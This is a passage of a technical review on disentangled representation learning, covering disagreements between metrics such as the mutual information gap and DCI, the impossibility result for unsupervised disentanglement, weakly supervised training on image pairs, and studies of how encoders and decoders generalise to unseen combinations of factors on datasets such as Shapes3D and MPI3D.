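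This happens with trained networks too. *From Core to Detail* (2026) tested a method that spread each hue in Shapes3D evenly over a pair of coordinates. The method scored below three kinds of VAE on the mutual information gap, but one version scored above all three on DCI disentanglement.

The gap also has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalise a coordinate that encodes several factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that, on simple data, a strong penalty can gather all the information in a single coordinate, which makes the gap large even though no factors have been separated.

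| Representation | Mutual information gap | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| each factor has one coordinate of its own | high | high |
| one factor is spread over two coordinates of its own | low for that factor | high |
| two factors share one coordinate | can be high | low |

The choice of score can therefore reverse a ranking. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) compare two VAEs trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled by eye. The first has the larger gap (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI score (0.77 against 0.94). The researchers recommend combining the numbers as DCI does, ideally computing the score from both a classifier's importances and mutual information, because rankings also depend on how one estimates the link between factors and coordinates.

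Both scores can miss some forms of mixing. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe a yes-or-no factor that is "yes" exactly when two other coordinates differ. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the factor, but together they determine it, so a score computed one coordinate at a time misses this. Mahon and colleagues also found a VAE trained on Shapes3D in which one coordinate was the most informative for both size and colour, so common scores would match both factors to it. They propose matching each factor to a different coordinate, then removing that coordinate and testing how well a network can still predict the factor from the rest.

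A more basic objection, which Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) raise in *DAVA*, is that several lists of factors can be equally valid. The labels in Shapes3D give each colour as a hue, but amounts of red, green and blue would work as well. A score based on one description can be too low for a network that has learned another.

### Why images alone do not determine the factors

A mathematical version of the same objection shows that no method can succeed on every dataset. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for two or more factors, and the case of two is enough to show why.

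Suppose two factors *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a renderer *g* turns them into an image. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √2

*u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁) / √2

The new quantities also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *z*₂ and *z*₁. Both variances are 1, so the covariance is 0, and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. A plot of many (*z*₁, *z*₂) pairs is a round cloud of points that looks the same after the rotation.

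A second renderer that rotates *u*₁ and *u*₂ back and then applies *g* produces the same images with the same probabilities. Someone who has only the images therefore cannot tell whether the "true" factors are *z*₁ and *z*₂ or *u*₁ and *u*₂. Yet changing *z*₁ alone changes both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. FactorVAE's penalty doesn't help, because the total correlation is 0 for both pairs.

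The proof extends this to independent factors with any continuous distribution. It stretches each factor separately until it is Gaussian, applies a rotation that mixes all of them, and reverses the stretching. The factors in Shapes3D are discrete, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but a similar construction works. If the floor colours *a* and the wall colours *b* are numbered from 0 to 9, the remainders of *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* after division by 10 are also independent, each with ten equally common values. Together they determine both colours.

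The theorem shows that no method can succeed on arbitrary data without further assumptions. A method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its built-in assumptions, or *inductive biases*, happen to favour the factors people have in mind. These biases can come from the network's architecture or from the penalty.

### An experiment with 12,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the existing methods had suitable built-in biases in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets: dSprites, three noisier or more colourful variants of it, Cars3D, smallNORB and Shapes3D. For each combination, they used six penalty strengths and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting values and other random choices. This produced 12,600 networks, all with the same convolutional architecture and a representation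 with ten coordinates.

The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one, and no method consistently scored best.

Such variation would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs, but all the disentanglement scores require the true factors, which unlabelled images do not provide. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its input images, and found none that was consistently related to disentanglement.

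They also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen on a dataset with known factors would work elsewhere. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen network in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the noisy numbers *z*ⱼ, as intended, but the total correlation of the means, which researchers use as the representation, generally rose.

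Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn the factors from fewer labelled examples. The longer 2020 study, which added MPI3D and trained more than 14,000 networks, found signs of this benefit on Shapes3D for one type of classifier, but not across datasets. These results do not address whether higher scores help with unseen combinations of factors.

The experiment showed that a method's best run is weak evidence of the results a user without labels would get. It does not show that every unsupervised method is unreliable, because it covered one architecture and varied only the penalty strength.

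### Pairs of images that share some factors

Researchers responded by adding a little information about the factors. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, without labels for the factors or for which ones changed. For example, in two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm, one joint may have moved while the object and the background stayed the same.

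Pairs help because they break the symmetry in the rotation example. Suppose *z*₁ is the same in both images and *z*₂ is larger by 1 in the second. In the rotated description, *u*₁ and *u*₂ both change by 0.71. If the network has to keep one coordinate the same across the pair, it can't use the rotated description.

Which factors the two images share must also vary from pair to pair. If every pair shared both size and shape, a model would have no way to separate those two factors. If some pairs share size and wall colour and others share size and shape, size is the only factor common to both kinds of pair. Locatello and colleagues proved that under this condition, and with continuous factors, unlimited data and a known number of changed factors, any model that reproduces the pairs correctly is disentangled.

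Their method, *Ada-GVAE*, applies the idea to a β-VAE:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussian distributions for each coordinate.
2. Calculate the divergence δᵢ between the two distributions for each coordinate *i*.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
4. Treat coordinates below the threshold as shared, and replace their two distributions with the average.
5. Redraw both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

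If the divergences for five coordinates are 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.05. The network treats only the third coordinate as changed, so that coordinate has to encode every difference between the two images.

The researchers compared 6,000 networks trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, on the five classic datasets. The adaptive methods consistently scored higher, and remained competitive even against the best unsupervised networks, chosen using the true factors. They also did better when fewer factors changed between the two images. Networks that redrew the pairs with less error tended to have higher disentanglement, so this error could be used to choose good networks without labels.

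However, the image pairs came from factor grids. A program picked a value for each factor, redrew some of those values independently, and looked up the images for the original and changed values. In a real video, several factors may always change together, in which case pairs would not separate them.

### Unsupervised methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still work on the original problem and test on Shapes3D and MPI3D, but the strongest methods now replace the classic VAE with other image generators. Many use diffusion models or flow matching, two related techniques in which a network learns to gradually turn noise into an image.

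Progress has been clearest on MPI3D. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports these results for the version with simple renderings:

| Method | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| DAVA, the best VAE in the comparison | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| ClosedForm, the best generative adversarial network (an older type of image generator) | 0.523 | 0.318 |
| flow matching | 0.931 | 0.710 |

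The new method's lead over earlier diffusion models was much smaller, so most of the improvement came with the change of generator. Even a score of 0.710 is compatible with some mixing of factors, since on a dataset with seven factors, a coordinate that is equally important for two of them scores 0.64.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a diffusion-based method that found all six factors of Shapes3D. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, it beat the second-best methods by 8% on the FactorVAE score and by 15.7 to 21.4% on DCI. Such methods often represent a factor by a vector instead of one number, and the researchers compress these vectors before scoring them, so the scores are not quite comparable with those of a ten-number VAE.

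Some newer methods depend less on the random seed. In *From Core to Detail*, β-VAE had an average FactorVAE score of 0.83 on Shapes3D, with a spread of 0.15 between seeds, while the paper's new method scored 0.80 with a spread of 0.01. The new method's DCI score of 0.52 was higher than the best VAE's 0.42 but far below the 0.77 and 0.94 of the two hand-picked networks from 2020. The two studies used different kinds of classifier to calculate DCI, so part of that gap may come from the measurement.

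The impossibility result also applies to the new methods, and some papers now state their assumptions openly. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) presents a method called Cliff, which assumes that the distribution of the factors has sharp jumps aligned with the individual factors. The researchers found Cliff useful on Shapes3D even though the dataset does not clearly meet that assumption.

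## Whether disentangled representations generalise better

Many researchers expected disentangled representations to help models generalise to unseen combinations of factors. Suppose an encoder represents object colour in one coordinate and shape in another, and its training images include red pills and purple cubes but no purple pills. A purple pill then combines two coordinate values that the encoder has already learned separately, so the encoder should be able to infer both values, and the decoder should be able to generate the image from them.

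This hypothesis combines several claims that need separate tests. A disentangled representation might help a second model, trained on top of it, to learn from fewer examples. It might help that model ignore changes in factors that don't matter for its task. Or it might let the encoder and decoder handle combinations of factor values that neither has seen.

### Early evidence

The first support for the idea that disentangled representations generalise better came from single demonstrations, which Montero and colleagues review. A model called SCAN drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling from a description, although its training set did not contain that combination. In another study, a VAE redrew handwritten digits in forms missing from its training set, such as a thick 7. Neither result shows that disentanglement caused the generalisation, because the digit study did not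 compare more and less disentangled models, and SCAN's training set may have contained nearly identical rooms.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, ran a much larger comparison. They used dSprites and Shapes3D to build puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 arrangement of images with the last one missing, and six candidate answers. In every row, one to three factors stay the same. If the wall is blue throughout the first row and green throughout the second, and the two images in the third row both have a red wall, the answer needs a red wall too. The wrong answers are altered versions of the right one, so they can look similar to it.

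The researchers trained six variants of the VAE on both datasets, each with six penalty strengths and five random seeds, for a total of 360 encoders. They then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' representations. Networks with more disentangled representations needed fewer puzzles to reach a given accuracy. Most of the autoencoders reconstructed their images well, so the difference probably came from how the encoders arranged the information rather than how much of it they kept.

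Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of images. They also found a benefit, but only while the reasoning network had been trained on few puzzles.

These experiments measure speed of learning. The encoders were trained on images from the whole grid, and the test puzzles came from the same source as the training puzzles, so no part of the system had to handle a combination of factors left out of training. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also note that a high score on a classifier-based measure such as DCI may partly reflect how easy the factors are to read from the representation, not just how well the encoder separates them.

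### Redrawing combinations left out of training

Montero and colleagues (2021) directly tested generalisation to unseen combinations of factor values. They trained a plain VAE, two β-VAEs (β = 8 and 12) and three FactorVAEs (γ = 20, 50 and 100) to reconstruct images. They ran each model with three random seeds and reported the most disentangled run, a choice that favours the hypothesis. They also trained a *ground-truth decoder*, which has no encoder and receives the true factor values as input, so its representation is perfectly disentangled.

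| Split | Left out of dSprites | Left out of Shapes3D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| recombination-to-element | small ellipses at the bottom right, within a range of angles | cylinders of one size, seen from one angle, with floor, wall and object hues above 0.5 | all models succeeded |
| recombination-to-range | squares in the right half | pills with hues from 0.5 upwards | all models failed, apart from a few images |
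| extrapolation | every shape in the right half | floor hues from 0.5 upwards | all models failed |

Disentanglement did not help even on the element split, where a network can do well by relying on near-copies. The more entangled models tended to reconstruct the images slightly better, and the β-VAE with β = 12 often turned small ellipses into circles.

On the range split, entangled models drew a vague blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew a clear shape of the wrong kind, usually the most similar one that had appeared in that position during training. On Shapes3D, the models drew a few cyan pills correctly but did worse on magenta ones. Cyan is close to the green of pills in the training set, which suggests that the models relied on similarity to their training images. In the extrapolation test on dSprites, they drew objects that belonged in the right half near the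 middle, the closest position they had seen.

The ground-truth decoder also failed to draw the left-out combinations, despite its better pixel score, and here an imperfect representation can't be the explanation.

Redrawing an image may put too little pressure on a network to treat the factors separately. To test this, Montero and colleagues designed a *composition task* on dSprites. The network receives two images and the name of a factor, and has to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. If the first image shows a heart on the left, the second shows a square on the right, and the factor is shape, the network should draw a square on the left. The networks learned the task, and their representations became highly disentangled without any extra penalty. However, the loss still rose from 50 in training to 346 in the test on the range split, and from 32 to 19,139 on the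 extrapolation split, though it did not rise on the element split.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

When a model redraws a purple pill as a purple sphere, either the encoder has given the pill the wrong coordinates or the decoder has drawn the wrong shape from the right coordinates. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the representation to find out which.

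They used the composition task again, now with a fixed form for combining the two representations *z*₁ and *z*₂:

*z*_out = (1 − *c*) *z*₁ + *c* *z*₂

Here *c* has one entry per coordinate and is multiplied coordinate by coordinate. An entry of 1 takes that coordinate from the second image, and an entry of 0 keeps it from the first. A network can therefore swap one factor without changing the others only if that factor has its own coordinates. The networks the researchers examined most closely typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

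The researchers then matched each factor to a coordinate and plotted where the encoder placed the images. For training images, the plot of shape against colour is a regular grid, with a column for each shape and a row for each colour. A correctly encoded purple pill would appear where the pill column crosses the purple row, even though no training image lies there. If only the decoder were at fault, the encoder would place the left-out images correctly, but the decoder would still reconstruct them incorrectly.

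The encoder misplaced the left-out images. On dSprites and Shapes3D, it shifted them towards the positions of training combinations. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller, but the positions were more scattered.

In an autoencoder, the decoder also influences what the encoder learns, so the researchers ran two further tests of the encoder. In the first, they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to predict the factor values directly. In the second, they trained a complete model on the whole grid, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder without the left-out combinations. The encoder failed both tests. The ground-truth decoder had already failed without an encoder, so each half of the model can fail by itself.

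A high disentanglement score on training images therefore does not guarantee that the encoder separates the factors in new combinations. Even a network with a score of almost exactly 1 encoded the left-out pills at the wrong coordinates.

### Factors that affect the same pixels

All these failures involved shape together with position or colour. Montero and colleagues suspected that generalisation depended on whether the two factors affect the same pixels. In Shapes3D, floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the image, so a network can learn each from its own region. The researchers call such pairs *non-interactive*. They call shape and object colour *interactive* because the two together determine the object's pixels.

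They left out pairs of both kinds and compared the errors. The table shows the squared pixel error for one version of their model, a Wasserstein autoencoder, which is similar to a VAE but has a looser penalty.

| Dataset | Left-out pair | Kind | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | pill shape and cool object colours | interactive | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| Shapes3D | some floor colours with some wall colours | non-interactive | 5.1 | 6.4 |
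| MPI3D | cylinder and part of the arm's movement | interactive | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| MPI3D | cylinder or sphere and salmon background | non-interactive | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The encoder also placed the non-interactive combinations correctly. A second version of the model had a larger error on the left-out floor and wall colours (32.9, against 5.9 in training), but still far below its error of 224 on the left-out pills.

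CascadeVAE, which has both categorical and continuous coordinates, also failed on dSprites. This suggests that shape is not difficult merely because it is categorical and most of the networks had only continuous coordinates.

Interaction between factors does not predict every result, though. Horizontal and vertical position also determine the same pixels, yet a model trained only on circles could redraw them in a central patch left out of training, with a loss of 158 against 116 in training. When training left out a corner instead, the loss was 4,313 there against 114 in training. The central patch has training positions on all sides, so the model could interpolate. When the researchers added a second shape and left only one of the two out of the centre, the model failed in the centre too.

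### When only the predictor meets something new

In many applications, an encoder first learns from a large set of unlabelled images, and a smaller *predictor* then learns a task from the encoder's representation using a few labels. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) separated changes that are new only to the predictor from changes that are also new to the encoder.

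Their images show a robot finger with three joints next to a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. Some combinations are impossible because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset has 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot and a million simulated images, which cover about 0.065% of the possible combinations.

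Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs on images with eight of the twelve cube colours. Half learned from single images and half from pairs that differ in one factor. Only the pairs led to high disentanglement, and 29% of the models trained on them had a DCI score above 0.99. The researchers then trained predictors on each representation for every factor except cube colour and tested them on images with new colours or on the photographs.

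| Test images | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|
| cube colours seen by the encoder but not the predictor | no | strong for decision trees, mild for neural networks |
| cube colours seen by neither | yes | weaker, but noticeable for decision trees |
| photographs of the real robot | yes | minor at best |

One of the tests shows why disentanglement can help in the first row. The predictors were trained only on red cubes and then tested on seven other colours. If colour has its own coordinate, that coordinate is constant during training. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it can't split on a constant coordinate, and its predictions don't depend on colour. A neural network may keep an arbitrary weight on the coordinate, because the resulting errors appear only with other colours. In an entangled representation,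 a new colour also shifts the coordinates that encode the joint angles, so both kinds of predictor make errors.

This protection depends on the encoder. If a new colour leads the encoder to report a wrong joint angle, the predictor cannot correct it. (Part of the correlation may also come from some other effect of training on pairs, since disentanglement differed so much between the two kinds of training.)

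Adding noise to the encoder's training images showed the opposite pattern, clearly reducing errors when test images differed in kind from those used to train the encoder and making no difference otherwise. With this noise, predictors located the cube in the real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis, though no robot acted on these predictions. Accuracy varied widely among the seven factors, so the result for the cube's position does not hold for all of them.

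### Why a decoder fails with perfect coordinates

The failure of the ground-truth decoder is puzzling because the decoder receives every factor separately. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in a simpler setting in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their decoder receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and must draw a blurred dot at that position in a square image *N* pixels wide. The training set leaves out a square block of positions in the centre but still includes every value of *x* and every value of *y*.

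For a position in the left-out block, the decoder drew several dots instead of one. It had overlaid dots from training that shared either the *x* or the *y* of the requested position. This happened with several encodings of *x* and *y*, all of them disentangled.

To find where the separation was lost, Liang and colleagues measured how the activations in each layer change when *x* or *y* changes slightly:

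factorisation = 1 − |*g*_xy| / (|*g*_xx| + |*g*_yy|)

Here *g*_xx and *g*_yy are the squared lengths of the two changes, and *g*_xy is their dot product. The score is 1 if the changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. It fell from layer to layer, so the decoder mixed the coordinates again on the way to the pixels. Training does not prevent this, because a decoder that has memorised its training images also has a low training error.

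Liang and colleagues found two repairs. Both make the network represent each coordinate separately as a picture, a step they call *forced rendering*.

The first changes the architecture so that each value of *x* and each value of *y* has its own learned *N* × *N* picture, and later layers combine the two. With an added penalty that favours pictures with a simple structure, the pictures turned into stripes, vertical for *x* values and horizontal for *y* values, and the decoder could draw dots in the left-out block. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on left-out ones.

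The second repair adds images of single stripes to the training data, one for each value of *x* and *y*, or 2*N* in total. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at each new position. A network also trained on a small number of dots from outside the left-out block learned to draw a dot where the stripes meet. The amount of data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to *N*, compared with about *N*³ for training on dots alone.

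The stripes give the network a lot of help, because they cross the left-out block and show what each coordinate looks like there. Shapes3D has no equivalent, since no image can show "purple" without a shape or "pill" without a colour. Liang and colleagues have not yet tested either repair on the standard factor datasets.

### Models that represent objects separately

*Object-centric* models divide an image into objects and represent each object with its own vector, called a slot. In Slot Attention, the best-known example, slots compete for parts of the image, and the decoder draws each slot separately before combining the results. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* tests this model on the pills that earlier models could not draw.

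Slot Attention reconstructed the left-out pills well, with a squared pixel error of 9.8 compared with 180 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. The researchers consider images with an error below 20 practically indistinguishable from the original. Part of the gap already existed in training, where the errors were 1.6 and 18.7. From training to test, the error grew about sixfold for Slot Attention and tenfold for the autoencoder.

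The model did less well on dSprites when training left out half of the heart's rotations. It seemed to identify the shape and angle but drew them badly. The researchers suspected that a heart at a new angle contains local details, such as the dip at the top, that no training image shows at that angle. They built a new dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares, with only straight edges and right angles. In this dataset, a shape at a new angle contains few new details, because training images of other shapes already include them.

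A simplified version of Slot Attention with one slot correctly reconstructed rotations of four pentominoes after half of their rotations were left out of training, while the autoencoder failed. The Slot Attention model also reconstructed three shapes that were missing from training altogether, although its error rose clearly when six were missing.

However, the representation did not encode shape in a general way. A classifier trained on it named the shape correctly for 97.7% of familiar images but only 49.9% of those with left-out rotations. A linear probe could not separate the shapes even on the training images. The model may therefore have learned to assemble lines and corners without representing "T" or "W" as such. Even without a simple code for shape, it redrew new combinations, which highly disentangled models had failed to do. Each test used only one random seed, so the exact numbers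 may vary between runs.

### Inverting a decoder

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders have a more basic difficulty. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The version for a 2026 conference, retitled *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, claims more cautiously that learning a decoder and then inverting it may be a much easier way to generalise to unseen combinations than learning an encoder directly.

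They assume that an image depends on several slots, such as an animal and a background, and that the slots interact only in limited ways. In the simplest case, the image is a sum of one part per slot:

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂)

Three combinations then determine a fourth. If *a* and *a*′ are two animals and *b* and *b*′ two backgrounds,

*f*(*a*′, *b*′) = *f*(*a*′, *b*) + *f*(*a*, *b*′) − *f*(*a*, *b*)

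For example, a decoder of this form that can draw a penguin in snow, a camel in snow and a camel in a desert can also draw a penguin in a desert. Brady and colleagues also allow interactions that are polynomials in the slots' coordinates. A designer can build such a rule into the decoder or add a penalty for breaking it. The rule also applies to unseen combinations, because these are only new settings of the decoder's inputs.

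An encoder has no equally simple rule. Its inputs are pixels, and the corresponding constraint applies only along the directions in which real images can change. These directions depend on the images, so nobody knows them in advance for unseen combinations. Brady and colleagues prove that if the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of coordinates, the correct encoder can have practically any first and second derivatives at a given point. Shapes3D images meet this condition, with 12,288 pixel values and six coordinates (6³ = 216). A penalty on the encoder's derivatives would therefore have no fixed pattern to enforce.

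A decoder only draws, so a system that has to recognise something must run it backwards. Brady and colleagues use two methods:

- *Search* starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the representation step by step until the decoder's drawing matches the image.
- *Replay* recombines slots from familiar images, draws the new combinations with the decoder, and trains the encoder on these drawings, for which the correct representation is known.

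They tested this on PUG, a dataset of photorealistic renderings of animals. Encoders trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on left-out ones varied enormously:

| Left-out combinations | Encoders trained with labels | Encoder of a VAE |
|---|---|---|
| animal and background | below 0.01% | 7.9% |
| animal and texture | 53.2% and 64.8% | 56.3% |
| two animals | 95.9% and 98.0% | 99.9% |

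The animals never overlap, so the last row resembles the non-interactive pairs in Shapes3D, and the encoders performed well on it. On animals and backgrounds, replay raised the VAE's accuracy substantially and search raised it further, both without additional images. Encoders pretrained on large image collections also did much better, but they required far more data.

The evidence is weaker for new combinations of two properties of the same object, the case in which the models failed on Shapes3D. Replay could not create new pairs of animal and texture because one slot encodes both, but search still improved the results. The theory also assumes that the slots in an image interact in a particular way and that the model already represents the familiar combinations correctly.

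### Which readings of the hypothesis survive

The evidence only partly supports the claim that disentangled representations speed up learning. They helped networks learn reasoning tasks when training examples were scarce, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable benefit when the task was only to classify the factors.

The claim about irrelevant changes holds if the encoder has already seen those changes. This is a reason to train the encoder on images that are as varied as possible, even if only a small fraction of them are labelled.

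Giving each factor a separate coordinate is not enough to ensure generalisation to unseen combinations, contrary to the strongest claim for disentanglement. The decoder given the ground-truth factors still failed on unseen combinations, and encoders assigned the wrong coordinates to new combinations of factors that affect the same pixels. Models did succeed when the factors affected separate pixels, but disentanglement may have contributed little to this, because a network can learn each factor from its own part of the image.

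Disentanglement may still be useful as part of a larger design. In the work of Liang and Brady and their colleagues, models handled new combinations better when something also controlled how the decoder combined the coordinates. It is not yet known whether such designs work for the shape and colour of a single object without extra images that show each factor alone.

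## How supervised networks do on unseen combinations and values

An encoder trained without labels might fail on a new combination because nothing in its training indicated which factors matter. Supervised training removes that explanation, because the network receives the correct value of every factor it has to predict. Montero and colleagues found that an encoder trained this way still misread combinations left out of training. Two much larger studies show how general the problem is.

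### Seventeen approaches on four datasets

Schott and colleagues ran the first large test, training more than 2,000 models across 17 approaches. Ten were network designs trained from scratch with labels. Three had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, before the researchers trained them further on the factor grid. In the other four, including β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, an encoder learned without factor labels, and a small network then learned to predict the factors from its output.

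Each model trained on about 30% of a grid and had to predict every factor as a number. The table gives R² for two of the designs trained from scratch: an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and DenseNet, a deeper CNN in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. The dSprites results are for the version with angles below 90 degrees, and the MPI3D results are for the photographs.

| Dataset | Network | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
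|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | CNN | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| dSprites | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Shapes3D | CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Shapes3D | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| CelebGlow | CNN | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| CelebGlow | DenseNet | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| MPI3D | CNN | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

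Both networks were close to perfect on random splits, so they had learned the task. Extrapolation lowered the score on every dataset. MPI3D was the hardest dataset, and no approach scored above 0.49 on its composition split.

Labels did help, as the four approaches with unlabelled encoders did worse overall than the supervised networks and scored between −0.17 and 0.11 on that same split. Among these four, a higher DCI disentanglement score went with a higher R² (a correlation of 0.63 over all datasets and splits). The small network on top of the encoder scored above 0.99 on every split when it received the true factor values as input, so it was not the cause of the low scores.

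Schott and colleagues varied the CNN's depth, training time and regularisation strength (regularisation is a penalty that discourages overly complex solutions), but found no improvement in extrapolation on MPI3D. Training on blurred, noisy, slightly sheared or partly erased images did not significantly raise the average extrapolation score on any of the four datasets.

### Why Shapes3D is the easy case

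On Shapes3D, most networks passed the composition and interpolation tests almost perfectly. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because everything in the image has a fixed place. The floor is always at the bottom, the wall behind it and the object in the middle, so a network can read each colour from a fixed group of pixels. In MPI3D, by contrast, the network has to find the tip of the robot arm before it can identify the tip's colour. In addition, three of the six factors in Shapes3D are colours, which change the values of pixels without moving anything.

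The results for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, fit this explanation. An MLP has separate weights for each pixel, so what it learns about one place in the image does not carry over to another. It scored 1.00 on the Shapes3D composition split, where nothing moves around the room, but −0.09 on the dSprites composition split, where the shape can be anywhere. CoordConv, a convolutional network (CNN) that also receives each pixel's coordinates, scored 0.99 on the same dSprites split, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary CNN. But it scored only 0.28 on MPI3D, so its advantage was specific to dSprites.

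The splits may also contribute, because the composition split leaves out pairs of values on MPI3D but not on Shapes3D. Camposampiero and colleagues' results, below, separate the two explanations better because their method leaves out pairs on both datasets.

MPI3D consists of photographs, but this seems not to matter. On the simple computer renderings of the same scenes, the CNN scored 0.23 for composition and DenseNet 0.33, slightly less than on the photographs. Schott and colleagues suspect that the scenes are difficult because an object turns in three dimensions and hides parts of itself.

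### Predictions for unseen values

To find out how networks fail at extrapolation, Schott and colleagues compared each prediction with the factor's average:

*r* = |*ŷ* − *ȳ*| / |*y* − *ȳ*|

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average. Suppose the training images contain object sizes 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, and a network predicts size 5 for an object of size 8. Then *r* = 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.33. *r* is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it equals the average.

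For the supervised and pretrained networks, almost all values of *r* lay between 0 and 1. The researchers describe this as *regression towards the mean* of the training set, meaning that the networks predicted values inside the training range when the true values lay beyond it. The ratio does not show how far inside the range the predictions fell. A network that always answered 6, the largest size in training, would have an *r* of 0.56 for the object of size 8. Because the formula ignores signs, a prediction on the wrong side of the average can also give an *r* between 0 and 1.

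Different architectures also made similar errors. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, their predictions for unseen values correlated with one another at 0.57 or more, but correlated negatively with the true values. The circular hue scale may explain some of this on Shapes3D.

It helps to compare the extrapolation scores on Shapes3D with those of some simple strategies. Suppose a network reads all familiar values perfectly and treats unseen values in one of three ways:

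| Prediction for unseen values | Average R² over the six factors |
|---|---|
| nearest value on the label scale that occurred in training | 0.92 |
| average of the training values | 0.23 |
| size and angle correct, hues blended around the colour circle | 0.51 |

The 13 supervised and pretrained networks scored between 0.25 and 0.68, worse than a network whose predictions stopped at the edge of the training range. However, a network that extrapolates size and angle perfectly can still score only 0.51 if it treats hue as a circle (last row of the table). A middling score on this split is therefore weak evidence of how well a network extrapolates size or angle.

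MPI3D has a related problem. Its extrapolation split leaves out one of the six object colours and one of the three background colours, but these colours are numbered arbitrarily, so no network could work out the number of a colour it has never seen. A network that predicted the training average for those two colours and everything else correctly would score 0.67. The best network scored 0.54, so the numbering may explain much of its shortfall, but not the much lower scores of most others. The composition split involves only the two joints of the robot arm and does not have this problem.

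### Familiar factors beside an unfamiliar one

When Schott and colleagues tested networks on images in which exactly one factor had an unseen value, the errors were mostly in predicting that factor. If training contained only small and medium-sized hearts, a network typically gave the wrong size for a large heart but still located it correctly. Scores for the familiar factors stayed close to those on a random split, although they varied more between networks.

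The researchers call this behaviour *modular*, and it counters the common criticism that neural networks mix everything together. It also makes the choice of score important, because a network may correctly predict five of six factors in an image with one unseen value, which earns substantial credit from an average R² but none from exact match.

### Accuracy at each level of similarity

Camposampiero and colleagues used exact match in their study of more than 5,000 networks. Besides dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D, they used I-RAVEN, which contains simple grey-scale shapes from visual puzzles, and CLEVR, which contains rendered solids that differ in shape, size, material and colour. The networks ranged from an MLP to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others.

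There are splits for each value of the similarity index *c*, where the smallest combination missing from training has *c* + 1 labels. The table shows the percentage of test images for which ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network, got every label right.

| Dataset | Labels | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 3 | 0 | 33.9 | 51.0 | | | |
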